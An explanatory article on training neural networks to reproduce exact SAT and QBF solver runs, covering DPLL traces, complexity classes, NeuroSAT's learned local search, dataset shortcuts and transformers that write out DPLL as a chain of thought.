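# Training neural networks to imitate exact solvers: SAT and QBF as tests of reasoning

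## SAT, QBF and the solver traces that networks learn to copy

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Exact solvers, which have existed since around 1960, are programs that search the possible assignments by fixed rules and always reach the right answer given enough time. Researchers have recently begun to train neural networks on written records of solver runs. The network learns to write out, step by step, what the solver would do with a given formula. The researchers then test it on formulas it has never seen.

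A network trained on solver traces may have learned the solver's procedure, or only what traces look like and which verdict usually comes at the end. On small formulas, both would produce similar text. Most experiments on the subject try to distinguish these two possibilities. They use SAT and quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), which add "for all" and "there exists" to the language and which researchers believe are harder.

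### Formulas and quantifiers

A variable such as x1 is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation: x1 or ¬x1. A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), so one true literal makes the whole clause true. A formula in conjunctive normal form joins clauses with "and" (∧), so one false clause makes the whole formula false. If every clause has three literals, the problem is called 3-SAT. Here is a small 3-SAT formula, F:

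F = (¬x1∨¬x2∨x3) ∧ (¬x1∨¬x2∨¬x3) ∧ (¬x1∨x2∨x3)

F has three variables and so 2³ = 8 assignments, five of which make it true. Eight assignments are few enough to check by hand, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰, far too many to check one by one.

A QBF in prenex form has all its quantifiers at the front, followed by a formula without quantifiers. The sentence ∃x1∀x2∃x3 F means that there is a value for x1 such that, whichever value x2 takes, some value of x3 makes F true. This can be seen as a game in which one player picks x1 and x3 to make F true, the opponent picks x2 to make it false, and they move in the order of the quantifiers. The sentence is true exactly when the first player has a winning strategy. The first player can choose x3 based on x2, but the choice of x1 must work for both values of x2. SAT is the special case where every quantifier is "there exists", so there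 is no opponent.

### DPLL on the formula F

The classical exact procedure for SAT is DPLL, named after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland. The solver picks an unassigned variable and guesses its value. Then it looks for clauses in which all literals but one are false. The remaining literal must be true for the clause to hold, so the solver sets it to true. This step is called unit propagation. If propagation leads to a contradiction, the solver backtracks to the latest guess whose other value it has not tried and switches to that value. It stops when all clauses are true (satisfiable) or when no untried value remains (unsatisfiable).

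On F, with the three clauses numbered C1 to C3 from left to right and "true" as the first guess for every variable, the run goes like this:

| Move | What remains of C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess x1 true | ¬x2∨x3 | ¬x2∨¬x3 | x2∨x3 |
| Guess x2 true | x3 | ¬x3 | (true) |
| Propagate: C1 forces x3 true, C2 forces x3 false | contradiction | contradiction | (true) |
| Backtrack: x2 false | (true) | (true) | x3 |
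| Propagate: C3 forces x3 true | (true) | (true) | (true) |

The verdict is "satisfiable", and the evidence is the assignment x1 true, x2 false and x3 true. If F had a fourth clause, (¬x1∨x2∨¬x3), setting x2 to false would also have led to a contradiction, and the solver would have gone back one level further, to x1.

In this run the solver never tried setting x1 to false, which would have satisfied all three clauses immediately because each contains ¬x1. Which value a solver tries first is a convention, but it can greatly affect the length of the trace.

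When the solver backtracks, it must keep the assignment x1 = true, whatever follows from it, and the fact that x2 = true has already failed. Together, these make up the search state. The solver can discard the details of how x2 = true failed without harming the rest of the run.

### Evaluating the quantified version

A simple recursive QBF solver takes the outermost quantified variable, tries values for it, and calls itself on the rest of the sentence. At least one value must succeed if the quantifier is "there exists", and both must succeed if it is "for all".

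To evaluate ∃x1∀x2∃x3 F, the solver starts again with x1 true. The next variable, x2, is universally quantified, so some value of x3 must satisfy F for each value of x2. With x2 true, setting x3 true breaks C2 and setting x3 false breaks C1. This failure rules out x1 true, so the solver can skip x2 false and try x1 false. Every clause is now true because it contains ¬x1. The solver checks x2 true and then x2 false, finds that x3 true works in both cases, and concludes that the sentence is true.

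The two runs use the same clauses and diverge at the first contradiction. DPLL then tries x2 false, because SAT requires only one satisfying assignment. The QBF solver has to abandon x1 true altogether, because the opponent would choose x2 true. It therefore can't use the assignment that ended the DPLL run (x1 true, x2 false, x3 true). Under x1 false, the QBF solver finds a satisfying assignment with x2 true but must continue, since the opponent might choose x2 false instead.

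A solver that stops at the first success can give a wrong verdict. Changing the first quantifier gives ∀x1∀x2∃x3 F, which is false because no x3 satisfies F when x1 and x2 are both true. A suitable x3 exists for each of the other three combinations, and a solver that tries "false" first would reach all three before the failure.

### How hard the two problems are

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input length. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, that proof is the satisfying assignment. SAT is also NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. Another such problem, described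 in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A fast method for one of these equivalent problems would give a fast method for all of them, and Fortnow counts tens of thousands.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The recursion above shows why QBF belongs there. It may visit 2ⁿ branches for n variables, but it only has to store the current branch. QBF is PSPACE-complete, so every other problem in PSPACE can be translated efficiently into it.

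Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. These classes are conjectured to be different. P ≠ NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". P ≠ PSPACE is a weaker claim, since it would follow from P ≠ NP. Yang, Srebro and colleagues call it widely conjectured in *PENCIL* (2025), a study that trains small networks on SAT and QBF traces. NP ≠ PSPACE, which would make QBF strictly harder than SAT, is also unproven. In November 2026 an AI-written proof settled an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, but Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

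One related conjecture has turned out to be false. The exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) held that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, for n variables, m clauses and any fixed clause length, Fortnow gives in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as

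$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent still grows, but slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a similar algorithm, which an internal Claude model had found independently, along with a machine-checked proof.

This changes nothing for anyone who wants to solve an actual formula. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that attains the bound above is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, a modern descendant of DPLL that learns a new clause from each contradiction it meets.

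The refutation does remove one argument about traces. Yang and colleagues had relied on ETH to say that a network needs exponentially many written steps for SAT. What survives is weaker. A network that computes each token (a word or symbol of text) in polynomial time, and writes only polynomially many of them, can solve nothing outside P. So if P ≠ NP, no chain of thought of polynomial length solves SAT in general, and if P ≠ PSPACE, the same holds for QBF. (A chain of thought is the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer, all of it kept in view.)

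DPLL in particular provably needs exponentially long runs on some formulas. When it ends in "unsatisfiable", its run amounts to a proof in resolution, a weak logical system, and some formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs. The standard example is a formula stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a guide to open problems, describes it as easy to refute by counting and exponentially hard for weak systems. A network that copies DPLL faithfully has to write out those long runs too.

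### Why researchers use these problems as tests

Every formula has a correct answer that a solver can compute, so the labels contain no noise or opinion. Researchers can also set the difficulty by choosing the number of variables and the ratio of clauses to variables. Yang and colleagues use 4.3 clauses per variable, which is close to the point where random 3-SAT formulas are hardest in practice and far above F's ratio of 1.

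For inputs that fit in a computer, no known method for solving SAT or QBF avoids search in the worst case. This makes the problems attractive tests of whether a network reasons, because there should be no general formula for the answer that it could have found instead. However, worst-case hardness concerns only the hardest formulas, and Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers and neural networks do fine on the problems people care about. A network can score well on a particular collection of formulas without any search if those formulas happen to be easy.

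A short program can also check each step. For example, given the formula and the search state, it can decide whether "C3 forces x3 true" is correct. Few other kinds of reasoning allow every step to be checked this way.

If a network outputs "satisfiable" with an assignment, anyone can check the answer without the trace by plugging the assignment into the formula. Unsatisfiability has no known short proof in general. Whether such proofs always exist is the NP versus coNP question, and Go Check Yourself listed the area as open on 5 December 2026. Similarly, the natural evidence that a QBF is true is a strategy for the first player, but a table of replies to everything the opponent might do can be exponentially large. So when a network labels a formula unsatisfiable or a QBF true, the written trace is usually its only evidence, and one illegal step can leave the verdict unsupported.

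### From a solver run to training text

To make training data, researchers generate formulas, run a solver on each and have it print its moves. The printed record is the trace. Formats differ from one experiment to the next; for F a trace might read

`x1=T x2=T C1:x3=T C2:x3=F conflict x2=F C3:x3=T SAT`

The usual network is a transformer, the type behind current language models, and it learns by next-token prediction. At each position it sees the formula and the part of the trace up to that point, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts its weights so that the token the solver actually wrote becomes more probable. With x for the formula and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the trace, training minimizes

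$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This loss conditions on the formula but does not count the formula's own tokens, because the clauses are mostly random and there is little in them to predict. The network is trained only to continue from them. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues cut a long trace into pieces, they count only the tokens that are new in each piece toward the loss.

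After training, the network generates freely. It receives a formula and writes one token at a time, rereading the whole text before each new token, until it reaches a verdict. During training, the text before each position came from the solver and was always correct, but now the network writes that text itself and it may contain mistakes. If the network writes x2=T where the solver would have written x2=F, it has to continue from a text unlike any it trained on.

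Small error rates therefore add up. Suppose the network gets each token right with probability p, independently of all the others. Then a trace of T tokens is flawless with probability pᵀ. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues the sequence for a SAT formula with ten variables reaches 13,804 tokens. At 99.99% accuracy per token,

0.9999^13,804 ≈ 0.25,

so about three traces in four contain at least one error. (The 13,804 tokens include the formula, which the network does not have to write, so the true figure is a little better.) At 99.9% the chance of a flawless trace is about one in a million. To get 95% of the traces right, the network could afford only one error in about 270,000 tokens. For QBF with ten variables the sequence reaches 151,661 tokens, and there even 99.99% accuracy gives a flawless trace only about once in four million attempts.

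The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is only roughly true, so its estimate can be too high or too low. Much of a trace is copying, which a trained network may do almost without error, while most of the risk of error lies in a few tokens, such as the choice of where to backtrack to. Errors probably also cluster, because the first one puts the network in a state unlike those it was trained on. The calculation is still good for the order of magnitude, and it shows that a per-token accuracy that sounds excellent can be far too low for a long search.

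The scoring method matters a lot because a network can reach the right verdict through wrong steps. Answer accuracy is the share of formulas on which the final verdict is right, whatever the network wrote before it. If half the test formulas are satisfiable, guessing gives 50%. Trace rate is the share of written steps that match the reference solver's steps. Full trace correctness is the share of formulas on which every written step is legal for the procedure.

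These scores can disagree on F. Suppose a network reaches the contradiction under x2 true and then jumps to x1 false, skipping x2 false. It finds all clauses true and answers "satisfiable". The answer is right, and most of the steps match. But DPLL does not allow the jump, and on a formula whose only solution had x1 true and x2 false, the same mistake would lead to the wrong answer, "unsatisfiable". The jump is correct, however, in the QBF run on the same clauses. Trace rate also penalizes some legal searches. A network that tried x1 false first would be following DPLL's rules but would lose points for not matching the reference.

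### The origin in neural algorithmic reasoning

Training networks on the intermediate steps of an algorithm is older than the work on SAT traces. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) traces the field of neural algorithmic reasoning to a 2021 paper by Petar Veličković and Charles Blundell. The field's standard benchmark, CLRS-30, covers thirty textbook algorithms for tasks such as sorting and searching. The networks are usually graph neural networks, in which each node updates its values from those of its neighbours. They learn from the algorithm's internal state at every step (these states are called "hints") as well as from its final output, and each predicted state becomes the input for the next step. Researchers typically train on small graphs and test on much larger ones, hoping that a network that has learned the steps can carry out more of them. Length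 generalization means success on larger inputs or longer searches than any in training.

Here too, per-item scores overstate how well the networks perform. The usual metric is the share of nodes labelled correctly, but Schutz and colleagues note that a single wrong label in a shortest-path problem can make every path infinite. They report that earlier work struggled to exceed 50% on graph sizes outside the training range when a graph counted as correct only if all its labels were right.

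Most of the algorithms in this tradition run in polynomial time, so their step records stay fairly short. For NP-complete problems, traces are exponentially long in the worst case, and correct labels take too much computation to produce for all but small instances. Schutz and colleagues describe earlier attempts on NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP) as either tailored to one problem or worse than simple heuristics. With SAT, trace length becomes a problem well before formulas become hard to decide. A modern solver decides a ten-variable formula in a tiny fraction of a second, but the DPLL record can run to thousands of tokens, all of which an ordinary chain of thought has to keep in context.

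## Networks trained on answers alone, and the shortcuts that formulas offer

Training a network only on formulas and verdicts avoids the need for long traces. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained NeuroSAT this way in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. Its training signal was one bit per formula, satisfiable or not, yet it learned to find satisfying assignments. So a network can learn some kind of search without seeing a solver's steps. NeuroSAT's search is quite unlike DPLL, though, and a network can sometimes score well on verdicts without searching at all.

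### How NeuroSAT works

NeuroSAT is a graph neural network whose input graph has one node for each literal and one for each clause. One kind of edge joins a literal to each clause that contains it, and a second kind joins a literal to its negation. The graph for the formula F has six literal nodes, three clause nodes, nine edges of the first kind and three of the second.

Every node carries a vector of 128 numbers. In each iteration the clauses first add up messages from their literals and update their vectors. Then the literals add up messages from their clauses, take in the vector of their own negation, and update in turn. Let L and C be the tables of literal and clause vectors, and M the table of which literal occurs in which clause. In slightly simplified form, one iteration is

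$$C^{(t+1)} = C_u\big(C^{(t)},\, M^{\top} L_{msg}(L^{(t)})\big), \qquad L^{(t+1)} = L_u\big(L^{(t)},\, \mathrm{Flip}(L^{(t)}),\, M\, C_{msg}(C^{(t+1)})\big).$$

Flip swaps each literal's row with its negation's row, and the other four functions are small learned networks. After the last iteration, the model computes one number from each literal's vector, and the mean of these numbers determines the verdict.

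All nodes and all iterations share the same learned functions, so the network can run on formulas of any size for any number of iterations. Renaming the variables, reordering the clauses, or swapping x1 and ¬x1 throughout does not change the result.

Selsam and colleagues trained their network on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using 26 iterations, and tested it on formulas with 40 variables and almost 200 clauses. It classified 85% of the test formulas correctly, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. When the network classifies a formula as satisfiable, the literal vectors nearly always form two clusters, one for true and one for false. Reading truth values from these clusters gave a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas.

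A program that finds a solution for 70% of satisfiable formulas and answers "unsatisfiable" whenever it finds none would also score 85% on a balanced test set. NeuroSAT seems to do something similar. It starts with a low-confidence "unsatisfiable" and stays there until it finds a solution, when almost all literals switch within a few iterations to a confident "satisfiable". It never becomes confident that a formula is unsatisfiable. Its 96% accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas therefore comes from a default answer and is no evidence that it can refute a formula.

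NeuroSAT solves more formulas when it runs for more iterations. It solved under 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in 26 iterations, and 25% in about four times as many. Selsam and colleagues also encoded graph problems as SAT, such as colouring a small graph or finding a clique (a group of nodes that are all connected to each other). The network solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable formulas this produced in 512 iterations. It had trained only on random formulas, and a lookup of surface statistics wouldn't transfer this well to graph problems.

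### Local search inside the network

Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, looked for familiar quantities in NeuroSAT's vectors while it ran on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables. After the first iteration, the vectors encode exactly the majority-vote assignment, which gives each variable the sign it occurs with more often. In F, the variable x1 occurs only negated, so the vote makes it false and all three clauses already hold.

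Later iterations depend on support, a term from the SAT literature. A variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one in that clause. The DPLL run on F ended with x1 true, x2 false and x3 true. Under this assignment, x2 supports C2, x3 supports C3, and x1 supports nothing, so flipping x1 breaks no clause. Shoham and colleagues found that a single direction in the vectors, accounting for about 90% of their variance, tracks how many clauses a variable supports. From the 30th iteration on, the network flips fewer than two variables per iteration on average, mostly ones that support few clauses.

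That resembles WalkSAT, a classical local search method that repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause at random and flips one of its variables. The evidence for the match is good but incomplete. The encoding of support is noisier in runs that fail, as expected if the network relies on it, but the analysis does not explain the first 30 iterations, when the network flips tens of variables at a time. The paper also reports that a much smaller network, trained to reproduce NeuroSAT's vectors, solves just as many formulas. But according to its appendix, the small network solves only 16% of formulas at 4.25 clauses per variable, compared with 43% for NeuroSAT.

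*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation in terms of continuous optimization. In the paper's variants of the network, the variables' vectors start at random and gradually form two clusters, while the number of unsatisfied clauses drops quickly at first and then slowly. A run can get stuck, but restarting from new vectors can lead to a different result. Accuracy on 40-variable formulas rose from 84% with one start and 25 iterations to 93% with five starts and 125 iterations.

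However, performance drops quickly on formulas larger than those used in training. Given at most 100 iterations, a network trained on formulas with up to 40 variables solved 79% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables, 48% with 100, 17% with 200 and 3% with 400. Training on formulas with up to 100 variables raised the share solved at 400 variables to 36.5%.

On both accounts, the network keeps one complete assignment and improves it. Unlike DPLL, it doesn't record which values have failed. Without such a record, a search can't establish that no alternatives remain, which would explain why NeuroSAT never settles on "unsatisfiable".

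### Graph networks against classical search

Since the network does local search, it is fair to compare it with classical local search. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) tests both on random formulas with three or four literals per clause. QuerySAT in the table is a successor of NeuroSAT. Simulated annealing and Focused Metropolis Search are classical methods that flip variables at random under rules favouring fewer unsatisfied clauses.

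| Solver | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | Ratio limit, 3-SAT | Ratio limit, 4-SAT | Seconds per 3-SAT formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | about 47% | 3.8 | 8.1 or less | 14.6 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 | 134.4 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 | 1.8 |

The percentages cover formulas with up to 256 variables that at least one of the compared algorithms solved. The ratio limit estimates how many clauses per variable a solver can handle on very large formulas. The times are for formulas with 1,024 variables. The version of NeuroSAT shown here was trained without labels to leave as few clauses unsatisfied as possible, because the version trained on satisfiable/unsatisfiable labels did much worse. It still does worse on every measure than methods that need no training. The gap is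 much wider for 4-SAT than for 3-SAT, so benchmarks with only 3-SAT overstate how well graph networks perform.

A further limit comes from NeuroSAT's design rather than its training. The two clauses (a∨b) and (¬a∨¬b) together hold exactly when a and b differ. If six variables form a ring in which neighbours must differ, the formula is satisfiable with alternating values. If the same six variables form two rings of three, the formula is unsatisfiable, because three variables with two possible values can't all differ. In both formulas, every literal occurs in two clauses of two literals each. NeuroSAT gives all literals the same starting vector, so they stay identical through every iteration and both formulas get the same verdict. DPLL can settle either formula by guessing only one variable.

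The Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy is a series of increasingly powerful tests for telling graphs apart, and ordinary message passing corresponds to its lowest level. Higher levels separate the two ring formulas, but Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026) prove in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* that no level separates satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas in general. Random starting vectors also break ties like the one between the ring formulas. Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025) prove in *MILP-SAT-GNN* that a network with such vectors can approximate the correct verdicts on any finite dataset arbitrarily closely. In Peltonen and Wattenhofer's experiments, random formulas were largely distinguishable anyway, so the problem is probably minor on random test sets. Industrial formulas often needed more expressive power.

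### Formulas with one quantifier alternation

A network's inability to refute formulas matters more for QBF than for SAT. The simplest step beyond SAT is 2QBF, which consists of sentences of the form ∀X∃Y φ, with one block of universal variables followed by one block of existential ones. In *Graph Neural Reasoning for 2-Quantified Boolean Formula Solvers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted NeuroSAT to such sentences with eight universal and ten existential variables. They trained on sets of 40, 80 or 160 pairs, each pair containing one true and one false sentence. The networks fitted the training sets almost perfectly but scored about 50% on new sentences.

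The paper conjectures that the architecture causes the failure. To show that a 2QBF sentence is true, a solver needs a satisfying existential assignment for each of the 2⁸ = 256 universal assignments. To show that it is false, the solver needs one universal assignment and a proof that no existential assignment satisfies the formula under it, which is an unsatisfiability proof. Message passing does not go through assignments in order or record which have failed.

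Chen and Yang (2019), in *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, argue that the network can't simulate DPLL, because DPLL simplifies the formula as it goes while the network's graph never changes. They also construct update functions that make the same kind of network run WalkSAT. They state that they have not proved that such networks can't certify unsatisfiability.

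The argument from the fixed graph is weaker than it looks, because a marker in each clause's vector could record that DPLL has removed the clause, much as the vectors in the WalkSAT construction record whether each clause currently holds. The experiment is also inconclusive. It used 160 pairs, compared with NeuroSAT's millions of formulas, so the network may have memorized its training set and failed on new sentences because it saw too few examples.

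Networks have done better when guiding an exact solver. *Learning Heuristics for Quantified Boolean Formulas through Reinforcement Learning* (Lederman, Rabe and colleagues, 2018) uses a small graph network to choose the branching variable and its value inside CADET, a backtracking solver for 2QBF. The network received a reward when CADET solved the formula and a small penalty for every decision. On new formulas from the training family, CADET solved 120 within an hour with the learned choices and 110 with the standard hand-written rule. On formulas from a QBF solver competition, it solved 111 with the learned choices and 125 with the standard rule. CADET still makes every inference itself, so a bad choice slows it down but can't produce a wrong answer.

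### How a model can guess

Studies of traces usually include a baseline network trained without them, as the PENCIL study does for SAT and QBF. Interpreting the baseline's score requires knowing how accurate guessing would be on the same formulas.

For random 3-SAT, the most useful clue is the clause-to-variable ratio m/n. Very large formulas have a sharp threshold near 4.27, below which almost all are satisfiable and above which almost none are. If a dataset mixes ratios of 3 and 5, a model can be right nearly every time by counting clauses. Even a model that always answers "satisfiable" would be right at least 68% of the time on the 3-SAT test set of Skenderi and colleagues, where ratios range from 3 to 5 and at least 28,656 of 42,000 formulas are satisfiable. Their benchmark avoids this problem by counting only assignments that a solver finds.

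On small formulas the ratio says much less. A fixed assignment makes a random clause false with probability 1/8, when all three literals come out false. It therefore satisfies m independent clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

$$E[N] = 2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m.$$

For n = 10 and m = 43, the ratio of 4.3 that PENCIL uses, this gives 1,024 × 0.0032 ≈ 3.3.

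The average E[N] of 3.3 solutions can differ from the number a typical formula has. The share of satisfiable formulas equals E[N] divided by the average number of solutions among the satisfiable ones. If satisfiable formulas averaged five solutions, about two thirds of all formulas would be satisfiable. At a ratio of 4.3, each additional variable multiplies E[N] by about 1.13, so E[N] grows without limit as formulas get larger, yet the share of satisfiable formulas tends to zero. Rare formulas with enormous numbers of solutions then account for the whole average. E[N] drops below 1 only at a ratio of about 5.19.

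The threshold is sharp in large formulas because chance differences between them average out, but with only ten variables they don't. One extra clause changes the ratio of clauses to variables by 0.1, and which clauses are drawn can matter more than how many. At the sizes on which NeuroSAT trained, Shoham and colleagues put the transition anywhere between 4 and 6. A dataset of ten-variable formulas with a ratio of 4.3 therefore contains both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and counting clauses doesn't separate them.

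Other clues remain when the ratio of clauses to variables is fixed. If most variables in a formula occur mainly with one sign, setting each variable to match its more common sign makes an unusually large share of literals true, and the formula is more likely to be satisfiable. A network can add up these imbalances without searching. This should make it more accurate than always giving the same answer, by an amount that depends on the dataset.

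### What paired formulas remove and what they leave

Selsam and colleagues designed their training data to avoid such clues. Their generator adds random clauses one at a time, calling the exact solver MiniSat after each, until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. Negating one literal in the last clause gives a satisfiable partner. The two formulas have the same variables, number of clauses and clause lengths, and differ in only one of about a thousand literal occurrences. A model that only counts clauses gives both the same answer and so scores exactly 50%. A later experiment on written-out DPLL uses the idea in a dataset called "marginal".

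The pairing also makes the formulas unusual. In each unsatisfiable formula, every solution of the earlier clauses violates the last one. All literals of the last clause are therefore false in these solutions, so its variables take the same values in all of them. Negating any one of those literals makes the clause true in every solution, so the partner is always satisfiable. As a result, each satisfiable formula in the dataset has several variables whose values are fixed, and each unsatisfiable one would become satisfiable without its last clause. The satisfiable formulas also have few solutions. Mojžíšek and colleagues found a median of seven per formula in their training set with up to 40 variables. This makes the pairs a demanding test of search but a poor sample of formulas in general. A model that reads the clauses as text in the order they were generated could also learn that only the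 last one matters, unless they are shuffled.

Pairing doesn't rule out all shortcuts. In a second experiment, Selsam and colleagues hid one of three small contradictions, each three to nine clauses long, in every unsatisfiable formula. The satisfiable partner again differed in a single literal. The same architecture reached 100% accuracy, higher than in the first experiment, but with a less general method. As far as the researchers knew, it had memorized the three patterns, and they saw no evidence that it had learned a general procedure for proving unsatisfiability.

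### The cost of correct labels

Exact solvers can be too slow to label hard formulas, and a fast generator that knows the answer by construction avoids the need to run them. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove that if NP ≠ coNP, any polynomial-time generator of labeled examples for an NP-hard problem draws them from an easier subproblem.

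Suppose a randomized program generates correctly labeled formulas in polynomial time. The random bits it used to generate an unsatisfiable formula are a short proof of unsatisfiability, because anyone can rerun the program with those bits and get the same formula and label. The same works for satisfiable formulas, so the task of classifying the program's output lies in both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. If the program could generate every unsatisfiable formula, all of them would have short proofs and NP would equal coNP, which few researchers believe. Unless NP = coNP, the generated task is not NP-hard. It may still be difficult, since this argument doesn't otherwise limit its difficulty.

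Such data can be misleading in practice. Yehuda and colleagues trained networks on the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the results of one database query always include those of another. They labelled a small seed set with a theorem prover, then rewrote each example in ways that preserved its label to produce a hundred examples from each. The networks reached 94.2% accuracy on new data from the same generator, but accuracy was much lower on the complete set of 537 million small query pairs, which an exact solver had labelled, and on a separate set of larger pairs.

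The theorem matters little for the small formulas in experiments on traces. It covers only polynomial-time generators, but a program that draws random 3-SAT formulas and labels each with an exponential-time solver can produce any formula of the chosen size. For ten variables, it could try all 1,024 assignments. The theorem also concerns growth with input size, so it doesn't apply to a fixed size such as ten variables. Yehuda and colleagues cite NeuroSAT as an example of rewriting labelled seeds, but NeuroSAT's generator called MiniSat after every clause, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Its pairs are peculiar because of how the formulas were chosen, and unlimited computing time would not change that.

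The limit starts to matter when formulas become too large for exact solvers. One substitute that takes little compute is to choose an assignment first and keep only clauses that it satisfies. Each clause then has seven possible sign patterns instead of eight, and each literal agrees with the hidden assignment in four of the seven. At 15 clauses per variable, a variable occurs about 45 times, on average 26 times with the right sign and 19 times with the wrong one. The majority vote, NeuroSAT's first step, therefore already points towards the solution. In tests by Shoham and colleagues, NeuroSAT solved all such formulas, compared with 43% of ordinary satisfiable ones at 4.25 clauses per variable.

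## DPLL written out as a chain of thought

A network that writes out a DPLL trace keeps a record of the values that have failed, which NeuroSAT does not. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) first worked out by hand the weights of a transformer that solves 3-SAT by writing down DPLL's moves, then trained ordinary transformers on the same kind of text. The trained networks gave the right verdict on more than 99% of new formulas of the sizes they had trained on, but failed on formulas with more variables.

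### The trace, token by token

The formula comes first, in a standard notation called DIMACS. A number stands for a variable, a minus sign for negation, and 0 ends a clause, so F becomes

`-1 -2 3 0 -1 -2 -3 0 -1 2 3 0`

After a separator the network starts to write. Besides the literals it uses only four tokens: D, BT, SAT and UNSAT. A literal with D in front is a decision, meaning a guess, and a literal without D normally comes from unit propagation. BT stands for "backtrack". If the solver tries "true" first, the trace for F is

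`D 1 D 2 3 BT D 1 -2 3 SAT`

| Tokens | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D 1 | guess x1 true |
| D 2 | guess x2 true |
| 3 | C1 forces x3 true |
| BT | C2 is now false |
| D 1 | the guess x1 true, copied from the first attempt |
| -2 | x2 false, the opposite of the last guess |
| 3 | C3 forces x3 true |
| SAT | every clause is true |

After a backtrack, the network copies the part of the assignment before the last `D`, then writes the negation of the literal guessed there. So it writes `D 1` again, replaces `D 2` with `-2`, and omits the `3` that followed from x2 being true.

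The flipped literal has no D because it is no longer a guess. With x1 true, x2 true has failed, so x2 must be false. The missing D is the only trace of that failure in the new attempt, and the rest of the search depends on it. If x2 false failed as well, the network would look for the last D in the current attempt, find the one in front of 1, and continue with `BT -1`. With a D in front of -2, it would flip x2 back to true and go round in circles. (A sample trace printed in the paper does have a D there, but the formal rule and the published code both leave it out.)

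The search state is therefore the text after the last BT. Older attempts stay in the context, but the network needs only the formula and the latest attempt to write the next one.

The trace doesn't include any clauses. Someone running DPLL on paper would write down what remains of each clause after each guess, but here the network has to compute that internally before every token. Leaving out the clauses keeps the traces short. On the test formulas with ten variables, the hand-built network never generated more than about 140 tokens, roughly a hundredth of the length of the longest sequences in the format of Yang and colleagues.

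### Clauses and assignments as vectors

To check all clauses at once, the hand-built network represents each clause and each partial assignment as a list of 2p zeros and ones, where p is the number of variables. There is one place for each literal. For F the places are x1, x2, x3, ¬x1, ¬x2, ¬x3, and the clauses become

$$C_1=(0,0,1,1,1,0),\quad C_2=(0,0,0,1,1,1),\quad C_3=(0,1,1,1,0,0).$$

The assignment with x1 and x2 true is A = (1,1,0,0,0,0). A second vector, N, has a 1 for every literal that A does not make false. Here ¬x1 and ¬x2 are false, so N = (1,1,1,0,0,1).

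The dot product of two such vectors counts the places where both have a 1. So C·A is the number of literals in a clause that are already true, and C·N is the number that are not yet false. These counts provide the tests that DPLL needs:

$$\min_i C_i\cdot A \ge 1 \iff \text{every clause is true}, \qquad \min_i C_i\cdot N = 0 \iff \text{some clause is false}.$$

If C·N = 1, the clause has only one literal left that could make it true. Unit propagation then applies, unless that literal is true already. On F the counts run as follows:

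| Current attempt | Not yet false in C1, C2, C3 | Already true in C1, C2, C3 | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| D 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | D |
| D 1 D 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| D 1 D 2 3 | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 2 | BT |
| D 1 -2 | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| D 1 -2 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | SAT |

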